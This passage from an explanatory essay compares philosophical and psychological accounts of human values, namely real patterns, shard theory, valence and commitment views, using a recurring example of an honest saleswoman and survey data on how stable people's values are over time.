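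We normally explain Anna's behaviour by her honesty. One objection is that if honesty is only a matter of fitting the profile, "she returned the money because she is honest" seems to mean little more than that she did what she usually does. Dennett replies that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts the crowd much better than its colour or lettering does. A fair test of whether Anna's honesty explains her returning the money would have to leave that act out of the profile. If her discomfort about misleading people and her ability to spot deceptive brochures predict that she will return the money, and if she starts keeping the change when those dispositions fade, then calling her honest helps explain why she returned it.

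### Felt reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, have proposed another way people could form opinions about their own values. They start from remarks such as "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was disappointing," in which the speaker corrects a belief about what she values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people treat felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as the evidence for such beliefs, much as they treat what they see as evidence about the world. This differs from Bem's account, in which people observe their own conduct.

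In one example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so he concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When someone tells him they are healthy, his opinion rises again without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, so he partly discounts the disgust.

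Suppose Anna feels pleased when a client smiles at a compliment. Her pleasure might come from valuing kindness or from the prospect of commission. She initially gives each cause an independent 30% chance of being present, and thinks that either would be enough to produce the pleasure and that nothing else would. When she feels it, the probability that she values kindness rises to about 59%. If she then realizes that the commission was certainly at work, the probability falls back to 30%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

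Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to the idea that people learn *about* their values. He agrees that desires shift as people think and gain experience. But learning about something implies that there is a fact to learn, and he doesn't think desires converge on "our values". A woman who gives up the ideals she had at sixteen may have discovered what she always valued, or her values may have changed.

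Wentworth and Lorell replied that they claim only that people reason as if there were such a fact. They compare values to an apple in a computer-generated video. No real apple exists, but viewers can learn where its brown spot is and predict that the spot will still be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, viewers blame the television, not the apple. On this view, values are what Dennett calls a real pattern, found in what people find rewarding.

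But when there is no real apple, it is hard to say what would make the blue half a fault. If Anna stops enjoying singing while she is ill, she can say that the illness is hiding her love of singing, or that she loves singing only when she is well. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt. Wentworth and Lorell answer that well-accepted quantities can also remain uncertain even with all the evidence. Even if you knew the speed of every particle in a gas, a statistical estimate of its temperature would still have a margin of error. But that margin is tiny, and disagreements about values can be enormous. Some people would happily spend their lives in a machine that fed them perfect illusions, and others find the thought horrifying.

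Byrnes's objection can be at least partly tested. If people are learning about something fixed, their opinions about it should change less as they gain experience, and different ways of reflecting should lead the same person to similar conclusions. The second result would be stronger evidence, because opinions can also settle out of habit.

### What remains in dispute

Someone who accepts Dennett's account and someone who holds the source view can agree that Anna really does value honesty and that this helps to explain what she does. They disagree about how the pattern in her behaviour arises. Dennett illustrates the difference with two ways of making his striped pictures. In one, a program prints perfect bars and then adds noise. In the other, it scatters black dots most thickly around five positions in each row, without sharp edges. It then repeatedly picks a small window of the picture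 at random and changes all the dots inside to the colour of the majority. This second method produces fairly crisp bars, although the program never started from perfect ones.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs resemble the printed bars because there is an orderly process in the brain, which other influences partly obscure. Dennett thinks that many small causes produce the order, and that language makes it look sharper than it is. For example, Anna has to call herself either honest or not, although her dispositions vary by degrees. The source view is Fodor's position applied to values.

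The two kinds of picture look alike, but their errors differ. Printed bars nearly always have edges at exactly the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth dots, whereas the other method sometimes puts an edge at the ninth or eleventh. Errors could also help tell the two views of values apart. If Anna has a single lasting source of honesty and her commission only interferes with it, removing the commission, the tiredness and the fear of giving offence should make her behave in the showroom more as she does in shops. If many causes jointly produce her honesty, removing one will change the pattern of her behaviour, but there is no particular reason to expect her behaviour in the two settings to become more alike.

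Dennett points out that it can be sensible to use the simplest description of a pattern and ignore how the pattern arose. That is good advice for Anna's neighbour, who sees her in the same few situations every week. It is riskier for someone predicting what she would do in a very different situation, because a summary of her behaviour may hold only for the situations it was based on, whereas a lasting inner source would still influence her choices.

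## The view that values are many learned parts, each triggered by its own circumstances

On the view that values are many learned parts, values last and help to produce choices, as they do on the source view, but no single value is behind all of a person's choices. A value should carry over only to settings that resemble the ones where the person learned it.

The best-known version is shard theory, which Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published in 2022. They think human values consist of shards. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through past rewards and becomes active in particular circumstances.

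### From a reward to a value

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the process with a friend's smile. Someone tells a friend a joke, and seeing the friend smile activates the person's reward system. The brain then works out which recent thoughts led to the reward, a step known as credit assignment. It strengthens those thoughts, such as the decision to see the friend or tell the joke, along with similar ones. The next time the friend is nearby, the strengthened thoughts push the person towards spending time with the friend again, and this influence is a friendship shard.

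Pope and Turner also describe a baby who has tasted juice. Sugar on the tongue provides the reward, but the baby is also learning to predict its surroundings and comes to understand juice as a thing in the world. Under their theory, the baby's juice shard should attach to juice, as the baby understands it, more than to the sweet taste or the reward. If that is right, we should expect most people to care about more than their own pleasure, as they do.

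Several shards are often active at once, as when the baby sees both a pouch of juice and an interesting adult. Pope and Turner say that shards then "bid" for plans, but this is a figure of speech, since a shard may be as simple as a reflex. The juice shard does whatever has made drinking juice more likely in the past, which may include bringing a memory of juice to mind.

Something like this bidding happens in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes separate regions of its brain for tracking prey, fleeing predators and clinging to rocks. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and bodily state. Another structure lets the strongest signal through to the muscles and holds back the others. Brains can therefore choose actions by competition, but the lamprey's regions compete over movements, which are very different from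 values such as honesty.

Not every learned influence is a value. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Pope said that people's values affect both which plans occur to them and how they rank those plans. Someone working out how to get a woman out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, but probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what is easy or familiar. Pope replied that people distinguish their values from other influences partly by endorsing them, and that other people's approval shapes what they endorse. Most people want to go on being good, but a programmer wouldn't mind a pill that left her better at JavaScript than at Python. On this account, Anna's readiness to praise ugly tiles and her truthfulness are the same kind of learned influence, but she calls only the truthfulness a value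 because she and the people around her approve of it.

### Anna in three parts

The same parts can produce opposite behaviour in different settings, as a small model with invented numbers shows. Suppose Anna has three parts, each with a fixed strength, and each setting activates them to different degrees.

| Part | Strength | Activation at a shop till | Activation in a sales meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
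| Telling the truth | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeping clients | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Being liked | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each part's bid is its strength multiplied by its activation. If *t*, *c* and *l* are the activations of truth-telling, keeping clients and being liked, and the last two both favour a comfortable untruth, Anna is honest when

3*t* > 5*c* + 2*l*

At the till, truth-telling's bid of 3 exceeds the other parts' combined bid of 0.9 (0.5 + 0.4), so she returns the change. In the meeting, truth-telling's bid of 1.5 is less than their combined bid of 6 (5 + 1), so she flatters.

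Suppose that in an ordinary week Anna has 15 chances to be dishonest at tills, where she is always honest, and 5 in meetings with clients, where she never is. She is honest three times out of four, so "Anna values honesty" is a fair summary. Then her employer gives her more selling to do and the numbers swap. She is now honest only one time in four, which makes that summary false, but "Anna is honest except with clients" is still true because no part of her has changed.

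The model also predicts what she will do in settings where nobody has watched her. Suppose her employer puts her on a fixed salary, which lowers the activation of keeping clients in meetings to 0.2. She still flatters, by 2 to 1.5. Suppose instead that she stays on commission and a client asks whether she would have these tiles in her own kitchen, which raises the activation of truth-telling to 1. She flatters again, by 6 to 3. But if both happen, she tells the truth, by 3 to 2. An experimenter who tested the salary and the question only separately would wrongly conclude that neither affects her choice.

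These results assume that bids add up. If the strongest single bid wins, as in the lamprey, the fixed salary is enough to make Anna honest, because the bid for truth-telling is 1.5 and each of the others is only 1. Shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine, so even someone who knew the strength of every part in Anna couldn't use the theory to predict what she would do on a fixed salary.

### Concepts with feelings attached

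In an earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) starts from the same kind of learning but asks what a value is made of. He argues that a ranking of options can't define a person's values because it ignores what goes on inside the person. He describes a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats and so get fewer, even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would have to say that they prefer fewer treats.

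Sotala borrows a distinction from the theory of learning by reward. A situation's reward is what the learner gets there and then. Its value is the reward the learner can expect from that point on, given how it behaves:

V(s) = the expected sum of future rewards, starting from situation s

The pavement outside a bakery gives a hungry person no reward, but it has a high value because bread is a few steps away. Sotala suggests that the brain forms concepts by grouping situations that lead to similar rewards, and that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept records at least part of its value. Anna's concept of honesty, for example, might cover the situations in which candour has brought her trust or relief. On this view, human values are concepts of this kind that people have come to care about for their own sake, and some keep their appeal after the original rewards stop.

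Sotala cites as evidence a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it gave similar representations to some screens that looked different but had similar values. Feelings spread between situations much as value does in a learning program. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious whenever somebody might suggest one.

A concept can cover situations that have little in common on the surface. If Anna has a concept of honesty of the kind Sotala describes, she may feel uneasy the first time she sees a misleading brochure, even though nobody has ever rewarded or punished her over one. Sotala's parts could therefore carry over to more new situations than a habit tied to tills.

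Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives language a larger role. He thinks people acquire most of their value concepts as they acquire the rest of their vocabulary, by absorbing how others talk. A child hears "honest" alongside "good" and "trustworthy", and the good feeling attached to those words spreads to "honest". He thinks the same process explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together. Hunger and danger still dominate when they are present, but in a comfortable life they leave many choices open. People then decide by asking what they *should* do, a question their culture has taught them to answer.

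If Millidge is right, Anna may value honesty mainly because people talked about it approvingly when she was small. That is hard to reconcile with shard theory, in which a part gets its strength from rewards that followed the person's own thoughts. Pope and Turner could reply that a parent's approval is itself a reward, but they would then have to show that talk without approval has little effect.

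### What people are born with

All these accounts need something innate, because learning from reward can't begin until something counts as a reward. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that people's desires converge on fixed values, has described this starting point in the most detail. In *Valence & Normativity*, he describes innate drives as circuits built by the genome, largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He includes drives related to compassion, revenge, guilt and being liked, and suspects there are hundreds more. People build learned desires, such as the desire to get out of debt, from concepts they learn during their lives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar division between a teacher and a learner, both built into the brain by evolution.

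In Byrnes's model, the brain gives every thought a single number, its valence. The brain keeps a thought with positive valence in mind, where it may lead to action, and drops one with negative valence. A thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its ingredients, and the weights depend on what the person is attending to. Going to the gym is attractive when a person thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but unattractive when they think of it as an hour in a loud, cold room. The circumstances that trigger one of Anna's parts may therefore be her own thoughts. She might flatter a couple while thinking of it as reassuring nervous people, and stop if she thought of it as lying to customers.

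Sotala focuses on what people like, because wanting something without liking it seems to him closer to a compulsion than to a value. Byrnes, in the introduction to his series on valence, says that by valence he means something closer to motivation than to pleasure. A smoker's craving for cigarettes they don't enjoy therefore has high valence for Byrnes, but Sotala would hesitate to count it among the smoker's values.

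They also use the word "values" differently. Byrnes is willing to define a person's values as whatever she says they are when asked. He points out that when Anna says "I care about honesty", she is mostly thinking about saying those words and how they will sound. That thought can be very attractive even if telling a client the truth is not, so her answer may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what she does at work. Byrnes would expect her to feel bad about the flattery, make excuses for it or avoid thinking about it. If she did none of these, he would conclude that honesty wasn't one of her values.

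Pope and Turner took much of their picture of the brain from Byrnes, and they agree with him that the genome can't refer directly to concepts a person has yet to learn. It can't, for example, connect a fear circuit to the concept of death, because that concept probably doesn't form in a predictable place. Pope told Filan that the genome does lay out the cortex at birth, but that this layout contains little information about behaviour.

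These accounts differ on how much evolution built into the rewards. Byrnes thinks the facial expression and feeling of disgust are innate, but that people learn the concept, which differs between cultures, and many of its triggers. The origin of deference to authority is less clear. Shard theory treats it as something children learn because it is rewarded. Byrnes suspects that a few innate reactions to status also contribute, but he isn't sure what they are. Sotala is willing to treat more as innate, including emotional reactions and perhaps an aversion to sex with siblings. Millidge treats less as innate. He stresses bodily needs and thinks values are only loosely connected to anything innate.

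The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory can't be right because many values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. Turner answers that mathematical ability is heritable too, although nobody is born knowing any mathematics. Genes might affect how well a region of the brain learns or how its cells first connect. They might also act more directly, since Byrnes thinks people differ in how strong their drives are. A child born with a strong drive to be liked gets more reward from every smile, so she may grow up to value approval more than her sister does. Heritability is therefore compatible with learned values, but shard theory can accommodate it so easily that it isn't evidence for the theory either.

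### What the view rules out

In principle, shard theory rules out any value that no reward in a person's past could have strengthened. It also implies that two children with the same innate drives and similar experiences could develop different values if those experiences came in a different order.

In practice, this view is hard to disprove. If Anna were honest in a setting unlike any where her honesty had been rewarded, its defenders could say that the habit had generalized from somewhere else. Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes has the same weakness. To test the view, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a similar setting and which rewards are supposed to have built the part.

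An experiment that Sotala cites is a problem for the simplest version of this view. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but when their bodies were short of salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition. Past reward can't explain this, because the taste had been unpleasant until then. Byrnes's model explains it better, because an innate drive can immediately change how attractive something is. What activates a part, and even whether it attracts or repels, can therefore depend on the state of the body as well as on the surroundings.

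### Counting the parts

We can't tell from Anna's choices how strong each part is or how many parts she has. Only the product of strength and activation affects her behaviour, so truth-telling with a strength of 6 and half the activation would produce the same choices. We could also merge keeping clients and being liked into one part, "pleasing people", which bids 0.9 at the till and 6 in the meeting. Anna would then have two parts instead of three, but would behave the same in both places.

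It would help to observe Anna where only one of the two motives is likely to apply. Suppose a former client, who has paid in full and is moving abroad, shows her his finished kitchen. If she gushes over it, a wish to keep clients is unlikely to be the reason. But this would show only that her behaviour responds to two kinds of circumstance, not that two separate parts of her produce it. If we can identify these parts only from behaviour, they are a more detailed summary of that behaviour, and the view loses much of what distinguishes it from the summary view.

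Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a person. Artificial neural networks are easier to inspect, and Turner says work on a network trained to solve mazes has given him evidence of several influences on its behaviour that depend on the situation. Nobody has done equivalent work on honesty in a human brain, although neuroscientists have evidence of several systems that control behaviour.

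Proponents are fairly open about how speculative this view is. Millidge expects many of his details to be wrong. Sotala wrote that his framework was too unspecific to make new predictions and that he hadn't yet considered the neuroscience in depth. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to particular cues. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular situations. Suppose Anna reads an essay arguing that flattery is a form of contempt, and within a week she is blunter at work, at home and with her friends. It is hard to see how separate rewards in each setting could have caused this change.

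A contributor to the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory* similarly objects that the theory describes animals better than the motives of adult humans, who can reflect on what they want. Shard theorists do allow for some of this, because they think certain shards come to plan ahead and so gain influence over the others. A shard concerned with health might steer someone away from the sweet shop, so the craving for sweets is rarely activated, earns no reward and gradually weakens.

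Anna's truth-telling part is outweighed in every sales meeting, but on a Sunday afternoon, away from clients, it might be as strong as it is at the till. She could use the afternoon to apply for a job that doesn't pay commission. If she keeps making such decisions for twenty years, her conduct may become much more uniform than the three-part model suggests, because she will have arranged her life so that the other parts are seldom triggered.

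## The view that values are commitments a person makes

If Anna spends a Sunday applying for jobs that don't pay commission, she would probably say that she has decided what sort of person to be, though we could also say that her truth-telling part is winning for once. Several philosophers take her description seriously. They think "I value honesty" is more like a promise than a report. A forecast of a dry evening is wrong if it rains, but if Anna promises a friend that she'll arrive by six and turns up at eight, she has broken a promise, not made a wrong prediction. Similarly, a person who says that she values honesty takes on a standard, which she can then keep or betray.

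### Failing a value and lacking it

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, separates commitments from dispositions, by which he means urges and tendencies. If a supposedly timid man keeps picking fights with strangers, we start to doubt that he is timid. But a person can fail often to live up to a commitment and still have it, as long as she is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better once she notices the failure, perhaps by building habits she lacks. Bilgrami is writing about beliefs and desires, but his test works just as well for values.

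Suppose a colleague tells Anna and Piotr that they misled a couple about their tiles. Anna winces, admits it and resolves to say less next time. Piotr asks what the problem is. By Bilgrami's test, Anna values honesty but failed to live up to it, and Piotr doesn't value it. Schwitzgebel's account also distinguishes them, but on his account Anna's flattery departs from the profile of an honest person, which makes "Anna values honesty" a little less true. For Bilgrami, the flattery leaves her commitment intact as long as she is ready to answer for it.

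The other views don't easily explain Anna's shame, which makes sense only if she is judging her conduct by a standard that doesn't come from that conduct. If her honesty were a summary of what she does, she could simply correct the summary after the flattery, to something like "honest except with clients". If it were an inner quantity, the flattery would be evidence that she had less of it than she thought, or that something had interfered. She might then be disappointed, like someone who finds that her French is worse than she believed, but it is less clear why she should feel that she had let herself down. Defenders of these views can add that people also hold themselves to standards, but they then need to explain what holding a standard consists in, which is what the commitment view is meant to explain.

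### Taking sides among one's desires

Harry Frankfurt offered such an account in a 1971 essay, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). People have desires about what to do and also about their own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He calls such a want a second-order volition and thinks nobody counts as a person without one.

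Frankfurt imagines two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. In Frankfurt's view, he has made that desire more truly his own, so he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than himself. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may have the same two desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt also counts all very young children and all animals with desires as wantons. He later adds a third addict, who is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it began to fade. We couldn't identify which man was which from a record of when each took the drug.

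In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. The unwilling addict might not care whether his wish to be rid of the craving prevails. He would then need a third-order desire to support that wish, and a fourth to support the third. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this stopped the series arbitrarily. And if decisive commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action. When Anna wonders whether to point out a crack in a worktop, she thinks about the crack and the client, and rarely about which of her desires should prevail.

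Watson proposes that to value something is to judge it worthwhile. Such a judgement brings some desire with it, but many desires come without one. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him may think that he is giving up something good.

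For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good and defensible life, when calm and not deceiving themselves. He requires calm because a desire can temporarily sway someone's judgement. When Anna hopes to win a large order, she may sincerely think that praising ugly tiles is a harmless courtesy. On Sunday she disagrees, and by Watson's definition her Sunday opinion is the better guide to what she values. He admits that few people have a worked-out conception of the good life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

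### Making up one's mind

If valuing is a kind of judgement, Anna doesn't have to study herself to learn what she values. The philosopher Richard Moran makes a similar point about belief. Someone who wants to know whether he believes there will be another world war thinks about governments and armies, and whatever he concludes is what he believes. In the same way, Anna can answer "Do I value honesty?" by considering whether honesty is worth valuing, for instance by asking what clients lose when they can't trust her. When she reaches an answer, she has made up her mind rather than uncovered a fact that was already there. Bem's man, by contrast, concludes that he likes brown bread from observing that he is always eating it.

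Moran accepts that people sometimes have to observe themselves. In therapy, the evidence may convince a woman that she feels betrayed by a dead parent, even though on reflection she doesn't think the parent betrayed her. She can describe the feeling but can't endorse it. Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. When he comes near the tables, he relies on his earlier resolution to stop him from playing. As a fact about his past, the resolution is weak evidence of what he will do. It has force only as long as he still accepts his reasons for making it, and he has stopped thinking about those reasons.

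Moran's point fits beliefs better than values. Deciding whether something is true settles whether to believe it. But Anna can think that scholarship, mountaineering and monastic life are all worth valuing and still choose not to value any of them herself.

Michael Bratman's account includes that choice. For him, valuing something roughly means having a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Anna's policy might be to treat the fact that a remark would mislead a client as a reason not to make it, and to give no weight to the commission it might earn. She may still want the commission. Bratman thinks the policy has a better claim than that desire to represent where she stands, because it connects what she plans on Sunday with what she does on Tuesday, and she can rely on it when making other plans. She doesn't have to examine her motives every time she acts on it.

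A policy can also conflict with what a person judges best at the time. Bratman (2005) considers two arguments that the policy may take priority in some cases of temptation. One appeals to the stability of intentions, and the other to which attitudes make up a point of view that is really the person's own. When a contract is at stake, Anna might judge it better to compliment a client than to be candid, and still have good reason not to give the compliment, because she has already decided how to treat clients.

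### Empty, inherited and conflicting commitments

A commitment that never affects what someone does looks empty. For example, a man might apologize for every lie he tells and, after thirty years, still lie as often as ever. Watson accepts that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, this would be evidence that he didn't hold it. Bilgrami requires the person to try to improve. Neither specifies how much is enough, but it seems fair to ask for an effort that involves some sacrifice. Anna could ask a colleague to interrupt her when she gushes, and accept that she will lose some sales.

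Bilgrami makes commitments harder to test by arguing that a sincere claim to have one is always true. He describes a woman who says she believes she is healthy but behaves as if she were worried about her health. He concludes that she does believe she is healthy, but also has a conflicting belief that she is unaware of. In his view, only her readiness to accept correction could show that she is sincere, and having the commitment requires that same readiness. But people sometimes mean what they say and then discover, when challenged, that they aren't prepared to change anything.

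This readiness also sounds like a disposition, which would bring the view close to Schwitzgebel's. Bilgrami allows that a commitment may involve such dispositions, but denies that it is nothing more. Adapting an argument from the philosopher G. E. Moore, he points out that someone can know all her tendencies and still ask whether she *ought* to act on them. That is a real question, unlike "He's a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" The argument shows that "committed" and "disposed" differ in meaning, but by itself it doesn't show that they refer to different things, since "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning yet refer to the same thing. Bilgrami replies that the difference in meaning would need explaining, and that Moore's question would arise again for any explanation in terms of natural facts. Even if he is right, a psychologist who wanted to find out whether Anna was committed to honesty would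 have to study her tendencies to notice, regret and correct her lapses.

Another objection is that people endorse what their parents taught them to. Watson answers part of this with the example of a woman brought up to avoid divorce. She may call it wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it, yet see no justification for staying in her marriage. Watson says this aversion isn't one of her values because it doesn't reflect her judgement. But upbringing can shape a person's judgement too. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth, might have exactly the volitions that Frankfurt describes. He concedes in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem. Frankfurt is less troubled by where desires come from. He thinks a willing addict may be fully responsible for taking the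 drug even if somebody else deliberately addicted him.

We could ask instead whether Anna would give up her commitment if she came to think the reasons for it were bad. But her upbringing also gave her many of the standards she would use to judge those reasons, and people often can't readily give many reasons for values they hold firmly. It may be more accurate to say that she inherited a commitment to honesty and has so far chosen not to give it up.

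Commitments can also conflict. A widow asks Anna what she thinks of some tiles that her husband picked out before he died, and Anna dislikes them. Anna is committed to both honesty and kindness and has never decided which comes first. Frankfurt thinks that an unresolved conflict between commitments can leave someone with no preference about which desire should move him, and that in severe cases it paralyses him or makes him a bystander to his own behaviour. Watson allows that one person may have several standpoints, though he suspects that someone who is deeply enough divided has none. Most conflicts are milder, and Anna could go for years without ranking honesty and kindness. Until she does, there may be no fact about whether she would fail by her own standards if she praised the tiles.

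### Keeping a commitment going

If values are commitments, they last because people maintain them. *The Politics of the Self* (Lenman, 2009) quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted". Other people often help a person keep a commitment. Anna may have promised a friend to stop flattering clients. As treasurer of a choir, she may have to give an honest account of its money every month, and her friends may tease her when she exaggerates. If she moved to a town where she had no such promises, roles or companions, we should expect her commitment to honesty to weaken, though perhaps slowly, because people don't normally reconsider a settled policy without a reason.

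Every view of values can explain why Anna might lie more after the move, but they differ more over what would happen to her shame. If a lasting inner source produces her honesty, she should keep feeling ashamed of her lies for years, even as she tells more of them. If honesty is a learned part of her that the new town rarely triggers, a weekend with her old friends should bring the shame back. If it is a commitment that she has stopped maintaining, her shame should gradually fade, and an old friend who criticizes her may have to persuade her all over again that honesty matters. Someone who becomes convinced that honesty is overrated can also abandon the commitment in an afternoon, while her temperament, habits and friends stay the same.

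Some supports control a person's behaviour without maintaining the commitment behind it. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song. Bratman says that Ulysses managed his later behaviour but wasn't governing himself while the sirens sang. A salaried job might control Anna's behaviour in a similar way. She would flatter clients less because she had less to gain, and we might not learn whether she was still committed to honesty until she went back to working on commission.

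## Do people's values last over the years?

If Anna's honesty comes from a lasting inner source, what she says matters to her at fifty should be much the same as what she said at twenty-five. Psychologists test predictions like this by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. They then look at rank-order stability and, separately, at whether the average for the whole group has moved. Either can hold perfectly while the other fails. Suppose three people rate the importance of honesty twice, ten years apart:

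- Ratings of 2, 4 and 6 become 3, 5 and 7. Rank-order stability is a perfect 1, but the average has risen by a point.
- Ratings of 2, 4 and 6 become 6, 4 and 2. The average is exactly the same, but the correlation is −1.

Neither figure describes a single person's priorities. To study those, researchers correlate all of one person's scores at one time with all of her scores at another. A high correlation means that her values have kept their order.

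### Important values change least

Lake and colleagues measured 20 values in 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019, using a best-worst survey with 21 sets of five values. Most participants also completed a personality questionnaire both times, which scored 15 narrow traits such as sociability and trust. The two-year correlation averaged 0.55 for values and 0.75 for traits, so values at first seem less stable than traits.

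The researchers suspected that these averages hid a difference between values people care about a lot and values they care about less. To look for it, they used quantile correlations. An ordinary correlation depends on straight lines that run through the middle of the scores, whereas a quantile correlation can use lines that run nearer the edge. The line for the 80th percentile, for example, has about 80% of the later scores below it, whatever the earlier score was. Lake and colleagues fitted one line to predict the 2019 scores from the 2017 scores and another to predict the 2017 scores from the 2019 scores. If the slopes of these lines are b₁ and b₂, and both are positive, the quantile correlation is

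√(b₁ × b₂)

Slopes of 0.90 and 0.94 would give 0.92. The calculation uses everyone's answers at every percentile, so the result isn't simply the correlation among the fifth of people who care most about a value.

| Value or trait | Ordinary correlation | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Concern for animals | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
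| Tradition | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sociability (trait) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Responsibility (trait) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

At the 80th percentile, the average was 0.77 for values and 0.74 for traits, so the difference had disappeared. At the 20th percentile, it was about 0.35 for values and 0.77 for traits. Lake and colleagues think people act more often on values they consider important, and that acting on a value strengthens it, while less important values shift with circumstances and moods. Their explanation fits the view that values are learned parts of a person at least as well as the source view, because it implies that values strengthen with use.

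Honesty may be an exception. Schwartz counts it as part of benevolence, and neither of the two benevolence values was steadier among people who rated it at the 80th percentile than among those who rated it at the 20th. Lake and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone is under pressure to be caring and dependable, whatever they personally value. If honesty follows the same pattern, Anna's high regard for it is no extra reason to expect her opinion to last.

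People may answer more consistently about the things that matter most to them, in which case the pattern would come from measurement error. Lake and colleagues reply that a best-worst survey gives the least information about values in the middle of a person's list, so error should make stability dip there. They mostly found that stability rose steadily with a value's importance. Stability also didn't fall sharply just below the top values and then stay low, as it should if people were sure only of their top few.

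These are good replies, but they don't account for the shape of the scores. When most people seldom pick a value, many scores fall near the bottom of the scale, which leaves the line for the 20th percentile little room to slope. The main exceptions to the climb were benevolence and security, which were the most important values in the sample and so had the fewest scores near the bottom. Part of the contrast between 0.25 and 0.92 for power may therefore be an effect of the scale. Fewer than four in ten of the 7,453 people who answered the first values survey were still in the study at the end. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and rules and less about excitement, so they may have been steadier than those who left.

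### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020, using seven surveys based on Rokeach's list of values. Rank-order stability averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and was 0.44 over the full 12 years.

The second figure is surprisingly high. If the whole loss from one survey to the next were real change, and the same thing happened at each of the six steps, the correlation after 12 years would be about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. Most of the loss must therefore come from something that doesn't build up, such as careless answers or passing moods. In a simple model, each correlation is the reliability of the questionnaire, R, multiplied by the true stability per step, s, once for every step:

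R × s = 0.53 and R × s⁶ = 0.44

The solution is R ≈ 0.55 and s ≈ 0.96, which makes the underlying correlation over 12 years about 0.80. A defender of the source view can say that this correlation is what matters and the rest is noise. A defender of the summary view can reply that the "noise" includes real changes in people's value states. Calling these changes noise assumes that a settled value lies underneath.

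Some of the measured change in people's values is certainly noise, because the Dutch survey measured stimulation and power with only one question each. Longer questionnaires probably do better. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years.

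Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's priorities in 2008 with their priorities in 2020, and found that most people's values lasted but some people's changed greatly. The median correlation was 0.70. For a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and for a few it was strongly negative, which means that they had nearly reversed the order of their priorities.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel and found that about half of the variation in value scores was between people and half was within the same person at different times. Steady upward or downward trends in individuals accounted for only 1% to 2.5% of the variation. Nearly all the rest of the variation within people was ups and downs and error.

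### Growing older

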